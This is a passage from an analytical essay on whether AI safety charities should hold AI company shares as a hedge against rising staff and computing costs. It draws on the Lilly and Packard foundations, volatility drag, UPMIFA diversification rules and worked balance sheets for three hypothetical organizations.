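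### Lilly's success

J.K. Lilly Sr. and his two sons created Lilly Endowment in 1937 with shares in their drug company, Eli Lilly. It supports education, religion and community development, especially in Indiana. The endowment had $105.9 billion at the end of 2025, up from $79.9 billion a year earlier, even after paying $3.85 billion in grants, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Eli Lilly shares made up $99.1 billion of the total, or 94 percent. A July 2026 filing valued the shares at $108.4 billion, according to Equibles' *Lilly Endowment Inc* (2026).

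Bloomberg's *Lilly Endowment Hits $80 Billion, Topping Gates as Largest in US* (2025) attributes the endowment's growth to Eli Lilly's weight-loss and diabetes drugs. If the endowment had sold most of its shares in the 1990s, Indiana's charities would have received far less money.

But people notice Lilly Endowment because its shares did so well. Suppose ten foundations each put $1 billion into a different company. Nine of the companies lose 70 percent of their value, and the tenth becomes twenty times as valuable. The tenth foundation now has $20 billion and is among the largest in the country, while the others have $300 million each. If every foundation had instead put a tenth of its money into each company, all ten would have $2.27 billion. The winner's record is almost no evidence of whether its trustees chose well, because the other nine also put their money into a single company.

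In June 2000, Packard would have looked like the success. Even after most of the crash, its assets had grown by 763 percent between 1991 and 2001, compared with 216 percent at Lilly, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *2002 Foundation Giving* (2002). (Packard's figure includes the founder's bequest.)

Lilly Endowment also has $6.8 billion in other investments and cash, enough for about 21 months of grants at the 2025 rate. A small charity would lack that cushion. If the imaginary safety organization put 94 percent of its $20 million endowment into one company, it would have $1.2 million left, enough for six weeks of spending.

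Neither foundation was hedging its costs. An Indiana college, for example, doesn't cost more to run when Lilly's weight-loss drug sells well. Lilly's trustees took the risk of depending on one company without getting a hedge in return, and the gains funded more giving.

### Volatility drag

A volatile holding tends to grow more slowly than its average yearly return suggests, an effect called volatility drag. In each row of the table, the two yearly returns average zero.

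| First year | Second year | What $1 million becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $1,000,000 |
| +20% | −20% | $960,000 |
| +40% | −40% | $840,000 |
| +60% | −60% | $640,000 |

In either order, a 40 percent loss takes away more than a 40 percent gain adds, because the loss applies to a larger sum. Volatility therefore reduces the yearly compound return by roughly half the variance. At 40 percent volatility, that is 0.4² ÷ 2, or 8 percentage points.

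Volatility drag lowers the typical outcome but not the average of all outcomes. If the shares were equally likely to gain or lose 40 percent each year, $1 million could become $1.96 million after two years, $840,000 by either of two routes, or $360,000. These four outcomes average $1 million, but an organization gets only one of them, so it can't rely on the average.

The drag is also tiny for a small holding. If an organization kept 5 percent of its money in these shares and the rest in cash, and restored that split after the first year, $1 million would become $999,600. So the drag is a strong objection to putting most of an endowment into one company, but a weak one to a hedge of a few percent.

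Spending after a fall does more damage, because an organization that sells shares at a low price no longer owns them if the price recovers. Suppose it has $10 million in shares, and the price halves and then doubles. Its holding returns to $10 million only if it sold no shares in the meantime.

1. If it sells nothing, it has $5 million after the fall and $10 million after the recovery.
2. If it sells $2 million of shares at the bottom to pay salaries, it has $3 million left, which grows to $6 million. It has spent $2 million but ended up $4 million poorer.
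3. If it pays the $2 million from a separate cash reserve, its shares return to $10 million.

With Hewlett-Packard's share price 74 percent below its peak, Packard had to sell nearly four times as many shares to raise the same amount as at the peak. It expected its 2003 payments to reach 8.6 percent of its assets, partly to soften the cuts for charities that were also losing other support. Those payments left it with fewer shares to benefit from any recovery.

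### The duty to diversify

An American charity that wanted to hold one company's shares today would also have to consider the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA), a model law that 49 of the 50 states have adopted with minor variations, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Charities*. It covers a charity's ordinary reserves as well as money that a donor has restricted. The original text, NCCUSL's *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* (2006), lists eight factors that a charity must consider when relevant. The right-hand column applies them to AI equity.

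| Factor | What it means for a cost hedge |
|---|---|
| General economic conditions | A recession could reduce grants and share prices together |
| Inflation or deflation | The organization's own costs may rise faster than other prices |
| Tax consequences | Usually minor for a charity |
| The investment's role in the whole portfolio | The shares are there to gain when costs rise |
| Expected total return | Relevant to a bet on AI, but not needed for a hedge |
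| The charity's other resources | Donors may already own AI shares |
| The need to pay out money and preserve capital | Salaries may fall due while the shares are down |
| Any special relationship to the charity's purposes | Probably weak for AI shares |

UPMIFA also requires a charity to judge each investment as part of its whole portfolio, which suits cost hedging. For the organization with a $7 million payroll, the best hedge at a correlation of 0.3 was $525,000 of AI equity, less than 3 percent of its $20 million endowment. If it bought a fund that held many AI companies and kept the rest of the endowment in a sensible mix, it would probably still count as diversified and wouldn't need an exception.

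A charity must diversify a fund unless it reasonably decides that "special circumstances" mean the fund would serve its purposes better without diversification. A large holding in one company would need this exception. The official comment, reprinted in the Colorado Code's *Standard of Conduct in Managing and Investing Institutional Fund* (2022), calls these circumstances "exceptional" and says the decision must rest on the charity's needs and not solely on a donor's benefit. The charity may consider whether keeping donated shares would bring more gifts from the same donor, but it must weigh this against all other factors.

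A donor can override the duty to diversify in the document that makes the gift. A wish expressed elsewhere, like Packard's encouragement to his trustees, might carry much less legal weight.

Cost hedging could count as a special circumstance because it concerns the charity's own needs, but the board would have to show that its costs follow one company's shares much more closely than they follow a broad AI fund. This might be true of a group that loses most of its staff to a single lab, if its salaries closely tracked that lab's stock. UPMIFA requires a reasonable effort to verify the relevant facts, and the few pay records that safety groups have published wouldn't support such a claim. Even if they did, the argument would justify holding only as many shares as the hedge required.

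The comment ties the eighth factor's weight to how far the charity uses the asset to accomplish its purpose. A university that buys the land next to its campus for a future dormitory is using the land for education, and UPMIFA's investment rules don't apply to such property. They do apply to assets that a charity holds mainly as investments and that have only "a tangential tie" to its purpose. Shares that an AI safety organization holds to pay its staff fall into this second category, even though its whole purpose concerns AI. Its case would be stronger if it used its shareholder votes to press for safer practices, though that would be a separate reason to own the shares.

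UPMIFA also requires a charity to decide within a reasonable time after receiving property whether to keep it. The board can keep donated shares or sell them, but it can't leave them in an account for years because nobody raised the question.

### Extra limits on private foundations

Most safety groups are public charities, but some of their funders are private foundations, which usually depend on one family or company. A safety group that relies too heavily on a single donor can also become a private foundation. Federal tax law places further limits on private foundations.

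- A private foundation and its insiders together can generally own no more than 20 percent of a company's voting shares.
- A foundation that makes an investment so risky that it jeopardizes its charitable work owes a tax of 10 percent of the sum invested. Managers who knowingly approve it can owe tax as well.
- Investment income, including gains on shares the foundation sells, is subject to a 1.39 percent tax.
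- The foundation generally has to distribute 5 percent of the average value of its investments each year.

The penalty for risky investments doesn't apply to shares that a donor gave, so it didn't stop Packard and Lilly from keeping theirs. But a private foundation that bought a large block of AI stock as a hedge would have to consider it.

The payout rule can force a foundation to sell shares after a crash, because the amount due depends on what its investments were worth earlier. Lilly Endowment has to distribute about $3.6 billion by the end of 2026 to meet its requirement for 2025. If Eli Lilly's shares had fallen by 74 percent at the start of 2026, as Hewlett-Packard's did after 2000, the endowment's assets would have dropped to about $33 billion, and it would still have owed the $3.6 billion, or 11 percent of what remained.

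## A worked balance sheet for three safety organizations

Packard and Lilly each kept far more shares of a single company than they could justify as a hedge against any cost. How much AI stock an organization can justify as a hedge depends on its budget, reserves and expected grants. The calculations below use three hypothetical organizations.

| | Research lab | Policy group | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|
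| Yearly spending | $20 million | $5 million | $2 million |
| Reserves | $100 million | $15 million | $1 million |
| Spent on staff | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Spent on computing | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Spent on other things | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Value of expected grants | $50 million | $5 million | $4 million |

At today's prices, the lab's reserves would last five years, the policy group's three years, and the small group's six months.

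### How volatile AI shares have been

The calculations assume that a basket of AI shares has a volatility of 40 percent a year, or about 11.5 percent a month and 2.5 percent a day.

Chip shares swung more than that in late 2026. The PHLX Semiconductor Index fell by 20.6 percent in July, 15.4 percent in October and 11.7 percent in November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026). Even so, it ended November 33 percent higher than it began the year. *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) lists one-day falls of 12.25 percent on 5 November, 10.73 percent on 20 November and 7.88 percent on 24 November. Even if the index hadn't moved on any other day that month, those three falls would imply an annualized volatility of more than 60 percent.

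Option prices show how much volatility investors expect. EconoTimes' *Investor Spends $93 Million on Puts Betting Semiconductor ETF Will Fall* (2026) reports that an investor bought the right to sell shares in a chip fund at $380 until September 2027. The investor paid about $46.50 a share when the fund was trading about 8 percent above $380. Under the standard option-pricing formula, that implies a volatility of roughly 47 percent a year. EconoTimes' *VIX Rises Above 30 as AI Investment Concerns Hit U.S. Tech Stocks* (2026) reports that the VIX, which measures expected volatility for the S&P 500 over the next month, briefly passed 30 percent the same day.

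A basket that also included software and cloud companies would probably swing less than chip shares, so 40 percent is a reasonable starting point. Returns also depend on the choice of fund. Nvidia lost 25 percent in November, while Broadcom lost less than 1 percent. In the week to 4 December, one large chip fund with 17 percent of its money in Nvidia gained 0.2 percent, while another with 6 percent in Nvidia gained 2.6 percent.

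### The other assumptions

| Input | Assumed value | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility of pay | 8% a year | Median raises at MIRI ranged from 10% to 32%, while pay for Redwood's two lead researchers hardly changed |
| Volatility of computing costs | 40% a year | H100 rents fell by more than a third, then rose nearly 60% |
| Correlation of pay with AI shares | 0.3 | Pay records from 2022 to 2024 show no such link |
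| Correlation of computing costs with AI shares | 0.3 | Rents and Nvidia's shares have moved in opposite directions since 2024 |
| Correlation of other costs with AI shares | 0 | None |
| Relative risk aversion (γ) | 3 | None, because it describes the organization's own preferences |
| Response of grants to AI shares | Half as large | Depends on the donors |

The spending shares are also assumptions.

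Both correlations are set at 0.3, which favors the hedge. If AI equity is hard to justify with these inputs, it will be harder to justify with correlations closer to the historical record.

### The lab's hedge before grants

Suppose first that the lab expects no grants, so its $100 million is all it has. The formula derived from Merton's model gives the hedge in four steps.

1. Each dollar of pay calls for 0.3 × (8 ÷ 40) = 0.06 dollars of AI equity. Pay is 60 percent of spending, so it contributes 0.036.
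2. Each dollar of computing calls for 0.3 × (40 ÷ 40) = 0.3 dollars. Computing is 30 percent of spending, so it contributes 0.09.
3. Other costs contribute nothing. The weighted hedge ratio is 0.036 + 0.09 = 0.126.
4. At γ = 3, the lab should hold 1 − 1/3, or two-thirds, of that ratio. The result is 8.4 percent of its wealth, or $8.4 million.

If γ is 1, the last step multiplies the ratio by zero, so the lab needs no hedge. With the γ of 1.5 that Dickens lists in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, the lab would hold $4.2 million in AI stock.

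Suppose AI shares gain 40 percent. With these correlations, pay would on average be 2.4 percent above plan and computing 12 percent above. The work the lab planned to buy with its $100 million would then cost about $5 million more. Its $8.4 million of AI shares would gain $3.4 million, which covers about two-thirds of the increase.

The lab should sell its $8.4 million in shares gradually over the five years, because it has less future work to protect as it spends its reserves. If prices don't change, it would sell about $1.7 million of shares a year.

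Computing accounts for 71 percent of the hedge but only 30 percent of the budget. The 71 percent figure assumes that a rise in rents lasts for the rest of the five years. If rents typically returned to normal after a year, a rise would affect only a fifth of the computing the lab plans to buy, and the hedge would shrink from $8.4 million to $3.6 million. H100 rents have already fallen and recovered once since 2024, so the lower figure may be more accurate.

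### How much uncertainty the shares remove

No amount of AI equity can make a cost predictable if the correlation between them is only 0.3. The table shows the effect of the best possible hedge on one year of the lab's computing costs, which are $6 million and typically differ from the budget by $2.4 million.

| Correlation with AI shares | Variance removed | Typical gap removed | Typical gap that remains |
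|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 5% | $2.29 million |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13% | $2.08 million |
| 0.7 | 49% | 29% | $1.71 million |
| 0.9 | 81% | 56% | $1.05 million |

The hedge works slightly better for the budget as a whole, because the changes in pay and computing costs that are unrelated to AI share prices partly cancel out. If pay and computing costs are uncorrelated, the lab's $20 million budget has a typical gap of $2.6 million, and the best hedge reduces it to $2.4 million.

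Reserving half of its computing at a fixed price would reduce the lab's typical gap for the whole budget from $2.6 million to $1.5 million, about five times the improvement it would get from shares. If it reserved all of its computing, only pay would be left to hedge, and the formula would give $2.4 million of AI equity instead of $8.4 million.

### Adding the grants

The lab also expects $50 million in grants. Their value moves half as much as the price of AI shares, so a 10 percent fall in the shares would reduce the value of the grants by 5 percent. The grants are therefore equivalent to $25 million of AI shares and $25 million of cash.

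Following Merton, the lab applies the 8.4 percent to its total wealth of $150 million and then subtracts the exposure it already has.

| | Without grants | With grants |
|---|---|---|
| Total wealth | $100 million | $150 million |
| AI equity wanted to hedge costs | $8.4 million | $12.6 million |
| AI exposure through grants | $0 | $25 million |
| AI equity to buy as a hedge | $8.4 million | None |

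The grants give the lab about twice the exposure that its costs justify. The lab would have a reason to buy shares as a hedge if the grants were worth less than about $20 million (one year's spending) or moved less than a quarter as much as AI shares.

A lab might also want AI shares for their return. If it expects them to return 5 percentage points a year more than cash, the same model adds $15.6 million to its target exposure at γ = 3. The target is then $28.2 million, which is $3.2 million more than the lab's exposure from grants, so it should buy $3.2 million of shares. Neither hedging nor the expected return would justify a purchase by itself. If the expected advantage over cash were less than 4 points, the lab would buy nothing.

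### Shares inside an index fund

The lab may already own AI shares without having chosen them. *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026) counted 41 AI-related companies that made up 48.7 percent of the index's value in October 2026. If the lab keeps $40 million of its reserves in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, it owns about $19.5 million of AI shares by that count.

| The lab's AI equity | |
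|---|---|
| Wanted to hedge costs | $12.6 million |
| Wanted for the return | $15.6 million |
| Exposure through grants | −$25 million |
| Owned through the index fund | −$19.5 million |
| Still to buy | None: about $16 million too much already |

The count depends on which companies qualify. Bianco's list, which he took from a J.P. Morgan strategist, includes eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment, whose shares may not track AI closely. AI shares have also fallen since October. But the lab would have a reason to buy more AI stock only if the fund had less than 8 percent of its money in AI companies.

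The AI portion of an index fund can grow without the treasurer doing anything. The Business Times' *US tech stocks’ market dominance presents new risks* (2026) put technology's share of the S&P 500 well above its level during the dot-com bubble. Greenberg's *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?* (2026) reported that the ten largest companies made up a record 43 percent of the index by July. A lab that wants less AI exposure could switch to a fund that holds equal amounts of every company in the index. Bianco's 41 companies would make up only about 8 percent of that fund, or $3.3 million of the lab's $40 million.

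But index funds are an imprecise hedge. Bianco found that the correlation between the AI companies and the rest of the index had turned slightly negative, so losses in the other half of the fund could offset some of the gain from an AI boom.

### The policy group

The policy group spends 90 percent of its budget on staff and rents no chips. Its weighted hedge ratio is 0.9 × 0.3 × (8 ÷ 40) = 0.054, less than half the lab's. At γ = 3, it would hold 3.6 percent of its $15 million, or $540,000, in AI stock.

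That holding would do very little. The group's $4.5 million payroll typically differs from its budget by $360,000 a year, and the best hedge would reduce the gap to $343,000. The $17,000 reduction is little more than one day's spending. Even that estimate may be too optimistic, because lawyers and policy analysts have many possible employers outside AI, and their pay may follow AI shares less closely than researchers' pay does.

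Grants remove the case for the hedge even sooner than they do for the lab. With $5 million of expected grants, the group's total wealth is $20 million, which justifies $720,000 of AI equity, but the grants already provide $2.5 million of exposure. Grants of only $1.2 million, less than three months' spending, would make the hedge unnecessary.

### Why the small group should hold cash

The formula doesn't apply to the small group. The formula is for organizations with future costs that can still change and money set aside for them, but the small group has already agreed to this year's salaries and rent and needs its whole $1 million reserve to pay them. Applying the formula anyway would put 8.4 percent of the reserve, or $84,000, in AI equity, because the group has the same mix of costs as the lab.

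Merton treats fixed commitments like these as negative income and subtracts them from an organization's wealth. If the group has $1 million and owes $1 million over the next six months, it has nothing left for a hedge, and holding the money in cash matches those payments exactly.

The group's later costs could rise with AI shares, but it will pay them from grants it hasn't received yet. If those grants are worth $4 million and move half as much as AI shares, they provide $2 million of exposure. Even if the group counted its whole reserve as wealth, its costs would justify only $420,000 of exposure.

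The main danger for the small group is a late grant. Suppose a payment due today arrives five months late, during a slump in which AI shares lose 60 percent. The group needs $833,000 to keep operating until it arrives.

| Reserve held in AI equity | Reserve after the fall | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | 6 months |
| 8.4% | $950,000 | 5.7 months |
| 50% | $700,000 | 4.2 months |

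If the group held half its reserve in AI equity, it would miss payroll in the last month. It could survive an 8.4 percent holding, but the holding would be pointless because a 40 percent gain on it would pay for only six days of work.

### A 60 percent fall

A 60 percent fall in AI shares would hurt the lab but come nowhere near forcing it to close, unless it held much more than the hedge requires. Such a fall is plausible. On 4 December 2026, the chip index was already 36 percent below its June record, and a further fall of 37 or 38 percent would put it 60 percent below. In the autumn of 2008, the index lost 44 percent in three months.

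The next table shows how many years of work the lab's reserves would fund if the shares rose or fell by 60 percent. Under the assumed correlations, a 60 percent fall would on average put pay 3.6 percent and computing costs 18 percent below plan, reducing the $20 million budget by about $1.5 million. A 60 percent gain would increase the budget by the same amount.

| Reserves in AI equity | Loss in the fall | Years left, costs unchanged | Years left, costs also lower | Years left after a 60% gain, costs higher |
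|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 8.4% | $5 million | 4.7 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 50% | $30 million | 3.5 | 3.8 | 6.0 |

If costs respond as expected, the 8.4 percent holding narrows the difference between a slump and a boom from nine months of work to three. The expected costs are averages, and at a correlation of 0.3 actual costs would often be far from them. If costs didn't fall at all, the lab would lose three months of work.

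Keeping half its reserves in AI equity makes the lab's future much less certain than keeping them in cash would. The lab could lose a year and a half of work in the slump, and lower costs would make up for only about three months of that. A holding this large is mainly a bet on AI rather than a hedge against rising costs.

The same slump would reduce the value of the lab's expected grants by 30 percent, or $15 million. That equals nine months of spending and is three times the loss on the 8.4 percent holding. If the lab held half its reserves in AI equity, it would lose $45 million in total, or more than two years of spending.

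The purchase date also matters. If the lab had put $8.4 million into a fund tracking the chip index at the end of 2025, it would have had about $11.1 million by 4 December 2026. If it had bought at the June peak instead, it would have had $5.4 million, a loss of $3 million, or 55 days' spending.

### Which inputs reverse the answer

The next table changes one input at a time. The middle columns show how much AI equity the lab would hold as a hedge if it expected no grants, compared with $8.4 million under the original assumptions. The last column shows how much the input would have to change before the lab with $50 million of grants should buy any shares as a hedge.

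| Input | Lower value | Higher value | Point at which the lab with grants should buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correlations (0.3) | 0: none | 0.7: $19.6 million | Above 0.6 |
| γ (3) | 1: none | 5: $10.1 million | Never |
| Volatility of AI shares (40%) | 25%: $13.4 million | 60%: $5.6 million | Below 20% |
| Volatility of computing costs (40%) | 20%: $5.4 million | 60%: $11.4 million | Above 95% |
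| Volatility of pay (8%) | 4%: $7.2 million | 16%: $10.8 million | Above 36% |
| Computing's share of the budget (30%) | 10%: $5.2 million | 50%: $11.6 million | Above 82% |

(When computing's share changes, staff take up the rest of the 90 percent.)

Only the correlations and γ can change whether a lab without grants should buy AI shares. The volatilities and the spending mix change the size of the hedge, but the lab would still buy some shares under every value in the table. So it is more useful for a treasurer to refine the estimates of the correlations and γ than the estimate of volatility.

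The two correlations can change independently. If pay has no correlation with AI shares, the lab's hedge falls only from $8.4 million to $6 million. If computing costs have no correlation instead, it falls to $2.4 million. If computing costs have a correlation of −0.3, which would fit the record since 2024 better than 0.3 does, the hedge becomes −$3.6 million. The lab's costs would then be a reason for it to own fewer AI shares.

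For the lab with grants, the size of the grants and their link to AI shares matter most. No γ is high enough to justify a purchase, because even a lab that wanted a perfectly steady amount of work would need only $18.9 million of AI exposure, and the grants provide $25 million. If both costs had a much stronger correlation with AI shares, such as 0.7, the lab would want $29.4 million of exposure and should buy $4.4 million, unless it already owned that much through an index fund.
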